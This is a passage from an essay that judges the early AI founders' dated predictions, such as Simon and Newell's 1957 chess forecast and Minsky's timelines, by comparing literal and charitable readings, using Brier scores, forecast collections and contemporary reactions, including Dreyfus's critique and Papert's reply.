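If Simon and Newell's prediction was a manifesto, the goal was a good one, but the route they recommended, searching selectively by rules of thumb, was only partly right. In 1980 a chess machine called Belle won the computer world championship, which was strong evidence that searching deeper could more than make up for knowing less about chess. AI researchers had been slow to accept this. The makers of another program, Blitz, started with a selective search and gave it up when they got a faster computer.

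If the predictions were meant as provocations, they could hardly have failed. Jones and Bergen cite a count of more than 800 claims and counterarguments about whether a machine could pass Turing's test and what it would mean. By that measure his paper was one of the most successful provocations in the history of science, but nearly all of those arguments would have taken place even if he had set the date two hundred years away. Simon and the other optimists also provoked the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who ridiculed the field's claims in a 1965 report and correctly predicted that its optimism would fade. Their predictions succeeded as provocations because they drew his reply, even though he was right.

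### What confidence does to the score

The literal column records a miss in the same way whether the author was nearly certain or only slightly hopeful. The Brier score distinguishes them. It is the squared gap between the probability *p* that a forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)².

Lower is better. For an event that did not happen by its date, the score depends only on how confident the author was:

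- 90 per cent: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81
- 50 per cent: (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25
- 20 per cent: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

Simon's chess prediction is either a terrible forecast or quite a good one, depending on the probability he had in mind, which he never gave. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. The literal reading requires the author to have thought the event probable, so a prediction that fails on that reading always scores worse than 0.25. This includes the forecast Turing called "probable" in 1951, if such a machine was impossible in 2000.

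The score for Good's 1959 guess depends heavily on how confident we take him to have been. If he gave an artificial brain a 30 per cent chance by 1979, as the illustrative figures assume, he scores 0.3² = 0.09 (lower is better). If he gave it a 90 per cent chance, he scores 0.9² = 0.81.

Lowering an author's confidence is a favour only if the events did not happen. Simon claimed that three of his four predictions came true on time. Suppose he had been equally confident of all four, and take the average score over the four:

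| Confidence in each | All four missed | Three met, chess missed (Simon's count) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.49 |

A defender of Simon can say that he was less sure than he sounded, or that most of his predictions came true, but together the two claims imply that he forecast badly. If three of the events happened and he had privately given each a 20 per cent chance, his private estimates were poor and his confident public predictions were more accurate.

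A manifesto or a provocation gets no Brier score, because its author was not stating a probability. Having no score differs from having a score of zero, which a perfect forecaster gets. Removing a failed prediction from the record for this reason leaves one fewer forecast to judge, but it doesn't show that the author forecast well.

### Collections of forecasts

Most people encounter the founders' predictions as a few entries in a larger collection. Armstrong and colleagues found few strengths in the 95 timelines they examined. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. The predictions showed no sign of converging over time, and those that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

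They had expected something like this, because experts judge best when they repeat a task often and learn quickly whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI does neither, and Turing would have had to wait fifty years to find out. The data did not support one popular explanation of the dates, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

Muehlhauser sorted a related collection of 65 forecasts into four groups. He printed 5 for the earliest AI scientists, writing before 1971, 18 for a circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, 23 for people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012, and 29 for everyone else. But

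5 + 18 + 23 + 29 = 75,

which is ten too many. He also wrote that the three named groups make up about 70 per cent of the collection. They contain 46 forecasts, which is 71 per cent of 65 but only 61 per cent of 75. The last group therefore probably has 19 members, and the 29 is a slip.

Suppose that we decide all five early forecasts were manifestos and remove them. They are under 8 per cent of the collection, so the overall picture hardly changes. If we put the 65 forecasts in order of the date they predict, the median is the 33rd. If the five we take out are the five earliest dates, which moves the median as far as possible, it falls between the 35th and 36th on the old list. The scores move little too. Suppose, for illustration, that every forecast had come due, that the five early ones scored 0.81 each and that the other sixty averaged 0.25. The average for the whole collection would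 be

(5 × 0.81 + 60 × 0.25) ÷ 65 ≈ 0.29,

and it would fall to 0.25 without the early ones. Nobody's opinion of AI forecasting should depend on that difference.

The first AI scientists, however, have a track record only if the five forecasts are counted, and it is a record of failure. The collection has little else from those decades, with only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992. All three came from people who extrapolated the growth of computer power until it matched their estimate of the brain's, so they are weak evidence of how the founders' generation judged its own work.

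Both verdicts are misleading, because collections of dated forecasts leave out everyone who declined to give a date. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no claims about how fast the field would move, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to write about the pace of progress. Claude Shannon, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth summer, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He expected "remarkable advances" in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but no spectacular results from simulating nerve cells in that time. This was a better forecast than Simon's or Minsky's, but it would not appear in a list of dates for human-level AI.

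Undated optimism drops out of the track record in the same way. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. John Pierce, the director of research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

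## Is the charitable reading fair, or an excuse made afterwards?

Philosophers defend charitable reading as the principle of charity. W. V. Quine applied it in *Word and Object* (1960) to a linguist translating an unknown language from scratch. If her translation makes the speakers assert obvious absurdities, she has probably translated badly, since people rarely believe such things. Donald Davidson extended the principle in the 1970s. A speaker accepts a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, and a listener who knows neither cannot work out both at once. Davidson argued that the listener must therefore assume the speaker is right about most things in order to work out what his words mean.

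Neither argument gives us much reason to reinterpret Simon's or Minsky's predictions. We already know what "within ten years" means, so we can understand Simon without assuming he was right about 1967. Davidson's assumption also concerns a person's beliefs as a whole, most of them ordinary, so it leaves plenty of room for a mistake about computers. Richard Grandy proposed a more useful version in 1973, the principle of humanity, under which we credit a speaker with the beliefs we could understand someone having in his position, including false ones. A charitable reader can therefore conclude that Simon sincerely expected a computer champion by 1967, if that was an understandable thing to expect in 1957.

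### The case for charity

Some softer readings rest on words that critics left out. Simon's sentence about "any work" came with a passage on the jobs people would keep, and Minsky told *Fortune* that people who loafed might never get their talking machine. Restoring these words corrects the record, and would have been right even before the predicted dates had passed. The occasion also matters, because a banquet speaker has no room for his evidence, as Simon admitted at the time.

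Muehlhauser points out that long-range forecasting had more prestige in the 1950s and 1960s than it has now. Governments paid for it at institutes such as RAND, which invented the Delphi method for pooling experts' forecasts. Philip Tetlock's book on how badly experts forecast did not appear until 2005. Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have been swept up in the optimism if he had spent less than fifteen hours on the subject, mostly talking to people like Simon and Minsky. He thinks he would probably have ended up closer to the sceptics if he had spent more than forty hours on it and had a serious brief to estimate progress.

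On this charitable reading, the founders meant their dates literally but had some excuse for being wrong. The excuse is stronger for their listeners than for Simon and Minsky, who had spent much more than forty hours on the subject.

### The case against

If a computer had won the world chess championship in 1966, hardly anyone would have suggested that Simon had only been setting a goal. If readers choose the manifesto reading only when a prediction fails, no failed prediction can count against its author. The timing of the testimony is suspicious, because the best evidence that Simon wanted to motivate the field is Hans Berliner's memory of conversations held after the deadline had passed. Robin Gandy did call Turing's paper propaganda before 2000, but he said nothing about the predicted date.

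A failure is still some evidence about what the author meant, because sincere forecasts probably come true more often than slogans do. Suppose, for illustration, that we start 70 per cent sure that a prediction was sincere, and that 30 per cent of sincere predictions of this kind come true but only 10 per cent of slogans. After a failure, the chance that it was sincere is

(0.7 × 0.7) ÷ (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.64.

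So the failure should lower our confidence that the prediction was meant literally from 70 per cent to 64. Readers who once took it at face value and now call it a slogan have changed their minds much more than that.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a limit on charity that seems about right. They look for the most reasonable version of a claim that could still turn out false, and only then ask whether it is true. They warn against weakening arguments we like or strengthening those we dislike, and note that Schopenhauer's satirical guide to winning arguments opens with these tricks. Under their rule, a reader may narrow Simon's "any work" to work in organisations, since Simon did so himself in an essay the same year, and the prediction can still fail. But the reader may not reduce the chess prediction to a claim that a computer would be champion some day.

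The founders also passed up early chances to withdraw their dates. Simon and Newell defended theirs within months. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes a second 1958 paper in which Newell, Shaw and Simon reminded readers that "we have predicted" an important theorem and significant music within ten years. They added a "further prediction" that reaching the necessary problem-solving power would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. Minsky was willing to disown a date, since he denied the *Life* quotation as soon as he saw it in print, but he did not withdraw the one in his textbook.

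### How people took the dates at the time

People who heard or read the predictions when they were new were better placed than we are to judge how the founders meant them, because they often knew the speakers and did not know how things would turn out. Their reactions can't show what a founder privately believed, but if Simon or Minsky had a reputation for naming dates for effect, someone would probably have mentioned it.

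Before asking Minsky in 1961 how long he would have to wait, Pierce opened the discussion with a lecture in which he admitted that he was no expert on computers. Muehlhauser quotes the exchange that followed. McCarthy called Pierce's general picture "almost completely false" because it was based on the machines of the day. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Minsky said he still thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas. After Minsky offered his bets, Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" He said it was "good clean fun" to talk about things that nobody can prove won't happen.

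Pierce evidently saw the undated optimism as a kind of game and thought a date would make it serious. Simon and Newell had already supplied dates, so someone who shared Pierce's attitude would have taken their four predictions more literally than Minsky's bets, and could have checked them in 1967.

Shannon, on the same panel, was more cautious than Minsky but did not join the sceptics. He described a chart on which the mathematician Ed Moore had placed computer scientists by how brain-like they thought computers were. Moore had put Shannon "a little left of center", on the believers' side, and Shannon put Pierce close to the middle. Shannon thought that many of the disagreements came from confusing existing computers with experimental and imagined ones. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of machine, in which groups of components shared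 a function, and that this machine might be very hard to invent. Two years later he warned that prophets of technology are usually too conservative, because they extrapolate in a straight line while science grows exponentially. Shannon was considering how long things would take, and nothing in his remarks suggests that he thought his optimistic colleagues were doing anything else.

The press treated Simon's date as a deadline. Burck wrote in 1964 that Simon had "formally predicted" the four events, and counted the years he had left. Burck also reported that by common consent the *Illiac Suite* was "no great shakes", and that one of the milder comments was that hearing it repeatedly led to exasperation. This weakens Simon's later claim that his music prediction had come true, because he had predicted that critics would accept the music. But the article reports Arthur Samuel saying that nobody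 had yet given chess enough time or thought. This supports Simon's later excuse that the effort he expected never came, and Samuel said it before Simon needed an excuse.

### Dreyfus, and the reply to him

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher whose brother Stuart was a computer specialist at RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Hubert through Stuart to evaluate its work on AI, which Newell and Simon led. Hubert's report, dated December 1965, lists the four 1957 predictions in its opening pages. He said it was too early to test them definitively, and hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to "measure their vision against reality".

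Dreyfus then checked progress on the chess prediction before its deadline. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and he found no program that could play even amateur chess, with the championship "only two years away". He also cited a shorter-range prediction by Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a program for proving theorems in geometry. In 1960 Gelernter claimed that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. By 1965 that date had passed, and Dreyfus declared the prediction "totally discredited". He described a recurring pattern in which easy early successes led to confident claims and then to unexpected difficulties.

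Dreyfus's explanation was that people think in ways programs did not. A chess player notices that an undefended rook looks interesting before he calculates, because the whole board influences what catches his eye. Dreyfus called this fringe consciousness. People can also tell what is essential to a problem from what is incidental, and can leave a word or a threat vaguely defined until the situation requires more precision. Dreyfus concluded that persisting in optimism "borders on self-delusion". This attacked the researchers' judgement but assumed they were sincere, since self-deluded people believe their own claims. His comparison with alchemists assumed the same, because the alchemists he had in mind expected to make gold.

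Dreyfus suspected Simon of concealing difficulties, and accused him of writing a 1962 article that gave the impression that the chess prediction had almost come true. Papert (1968) answered this charge in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft memo dated January, two months after the prediction's ten years ran out. He pointed out that the article was about people following rules to find winning combinations, and did not announce a chess-playing computer. Four months after the article appeared, Newell, Shaw and Simon published a paper calling the existing chess programs mediocre.

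Papert was a friendly colleague defending Simon's honour just after the chess prediction had failed. If AI researchers had generally understood the ten years as a slogan, this was the time to say so, but Papert didn't. He called it a "well-known prediction" and wrote of Simon's "original optimism", as one would describe a forecast that was too hopeful. His silence isn't conclusive, because he also noted that Dreyfus had not directly attacked the optimism itself, so he had less reason to explain it. But he wasn't timid in Simon's defence, since he thought that Simon and the other leaders of the field could more easily be accused of *understating* their achievements.

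### The survey of 1972

A survey removes some of the motives for exaggeration, because its respondents are not launching a programme or entertaining a banquet. In the 1972 survey that Muehlhauser reports, 27 per cent of the computer scientists expected adult human intelligence in machines within twenty years, and 32 per cent in twenty to fifty. If the second group spread its answers evenly over its thirty years, the median respondent expected to wait about

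20 + 30 × (50 − 27) ÷ 32 ≈ 42 years,

or until about 2014. So the typical specialist of 1972 was far more cautious than Simon had been in 1960. But more than a quarter of them were about as optimistic as Minsky had been in 1967. Dates like his were evidently something that a sizeable minority of specialists believed, and there is no need to suppose a rhetorical purpose to explain why Minsky gave one.

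The survey is weak evidence about 1957 because several early hopes had already collapsed when it was taken. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the respondents also were not asked how confident they were.

### Promises that work whether or not anyone believes them

The sociology of expectations studies how statements about the future affect people in the present. Harro van Lente, whose work in the 1990s helped to establish the field, described how a promise can turn into a requirement. A researcher says that a machine is possible, a funding agency puts it on its agenda, and rival laboratories join in because they are afraid of missing something. The researcher then has to deliver what he had only suggested. This can happen whether or not he believes his prediction, so its attracting money or recruits is no evidence that he doubted it.

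In the founders' time, the customers for machine translation helped to create the expectations that later disappointed them. Dreyfus reports that five American government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on it in ten years. He quotes Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, blaming the early enthusiasm on "over-zealous propagandists" and on the wishful thinking of potential users. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine translation of general scientific text was in prospect, and the government cancelled its funding for the projects.

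Claims can also become stronger as people outside the laboratory repeat them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie similarly found that people who relied on accuracy figures for nuclear missiles were often surer of them than the people who produced them, who knew the figures' weaknesses. Dreyfus describes a similar chain in chess. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon called their unfinished program good in the opening. The next year Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, said that chess machines would find the textbook replies to a master's moves up to some point in the middle game, and the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines could already play a good game. Papert objected that Dreyfus had left out Wiener's next sentence, which said that when the machines went wrong they would "go very wrong", so Dreyfus himself was responsible for part of the exaggeration.

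The founders' own dates don't fit MacKenzie's pattern. Simon and Minsky were building the programs, and they were more confident than Pierce, who wasn't building them. Journalists may have dropped some of their qualifications, but Simon's ten years and Minsky's generation were in their original predictions.

A post on the government procurement blog Acquisition Talk partly defends such optimism. It suggests that optimism can be useful because it gets people to tackle big problems, and cites the economist Albert Hirschman's idea of the Hiding Hand. Hirschman thought that people often underestimate how hard a project will be, start it for that reason, and then find the ingenuity to finish it. This might justify the predictions, but only on the literal reading, because the Hiding Hand works on people who underestimate the difficulty. The blogger adds that it is dangerous to lock in plans based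 on that optimism.

### A symmetry test

A fair reader should require the same kind of evidence for a softer reading of a founder's prediction as for a softer reading of a critic's. The evidence should also date from before the outcome was known.

Dreyfus's predictions also need a charitable reading. His summary says that significant progress on everyday language, on recognising varied patterns and on games like chess must wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype is the human brain. Digital computers now do all of these things. *AI prediction case study 2*, the web version of Armstrong and his co-authors' chapter on Dreyfus, calls many of his predictions "astoundingly prescient" but says that he pushed them to extremes. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI was impossible. The case study says there is "no reason to pay attention" to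 this later statement, because the 1965 text strongly suggests a limit on progress.

Muehlhauser, more charitably, thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with the techniques of the time, and that other passages in the report make this clear. This reading is fair because it relies on the report itself, but it doesn't account for Dreyfus's advice that researchers think in the long run about machines that were not digital. Papert also objected, with good reason, that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer a million times larger might succeed where the small ones failed.

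Papert was less fair about chess. He emphasized that a program had beaten Dreyfus while the report was in press. But when Dreyfus wrote that no program could play amateur chess, he was describing the programs he knew in 1965, and a later program does not turn that description into a failed prediction.

| Prediction | Softer reading | Evidence from before the outcome | Accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
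| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | A goal to galvanise the field | None; Simon stood by the forecast in 1964 | No |
| Simon, 1960: any work a man can do | Work in organisations only | His essay of the same year | Yes, but it still failed |
| Minsky, 1964: conversation in ten years | Only if people worked hard | He said so in the same interview | Yes |
| Minsky, 1967: within a generation | Only if people worked hard | None in the passage | No |
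| Dreyfus, 1965: a different sort of computer needed | Only for the programming methods of 1965 | Other passages in his report | In part |

The test also applies to what people say about their earlier expectations. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) wrote that his research programme had seemed difficult when he proposed it in 1958, and that he had "always considered it likely" that AI would be a difficult scientific problem. According to Muehlhauser, he told a conference in 2006 that the Dartmouth summer had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". The two remarks are compatible if he expected AI to be hard and it proved even harder. But he made the 1986 remark while arguing with Dreyfus and his brother, so it should be read as cautiously as Simon's 1998 email.

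### The founders in present-day arguments

People who cite the founders' dates in arguments about AI today nearly always read them literally. AGIRecord, the website that scores AI forecasts, lists Simon and Newell's chess prediction as made in 1958 for 1968 and marks it closed, noting that the best programs of 1968 were well below master level. It counts from the year of publication, which gives Simon an extra year, and lists no probability because he never stated one. It also counts Deep Blue's 1997 win as taking the world title. The entry is therefore strict about the date but generous about what counts as fulfilling the prediction. That seems defensible, as long as the same rules apply to forecasts whose dates have not arrived.

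Two earlier blog posts read the predictions in the same way. In 2020 the Conversable Economist blogger was struck by how much such well-informed authors had expected to change in about ten years, and wrote that sixty years later we were still some distance from the future they predicted. In January 2019 the Acquisition Talk blogger thought that only one of the four predictions had come true. He also predicted that probably no researcher or manager reading his post would see their career superseded by general AI, which could take forty years to check. His prediction is sceptical and hedged, but it has no date, like the optimistic predictions that Bellman and Pierce complained about.

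Some of today's forecasters also run laboratories, raise money and want public attention, so if their dated predictions fail, people will be able to read them as manifestos or provocations. Because these forecasters are alive, we can settle in advance whether they mean the predictions literally by asking them what would count as the event, how likely they think it is by the date, and whether they would admit they were wrong if it did not happen. Nobody seems to have asked Simon for a probability in 1957, and by the time interviewers questioned him about his predictions, he knew which answers would help him.
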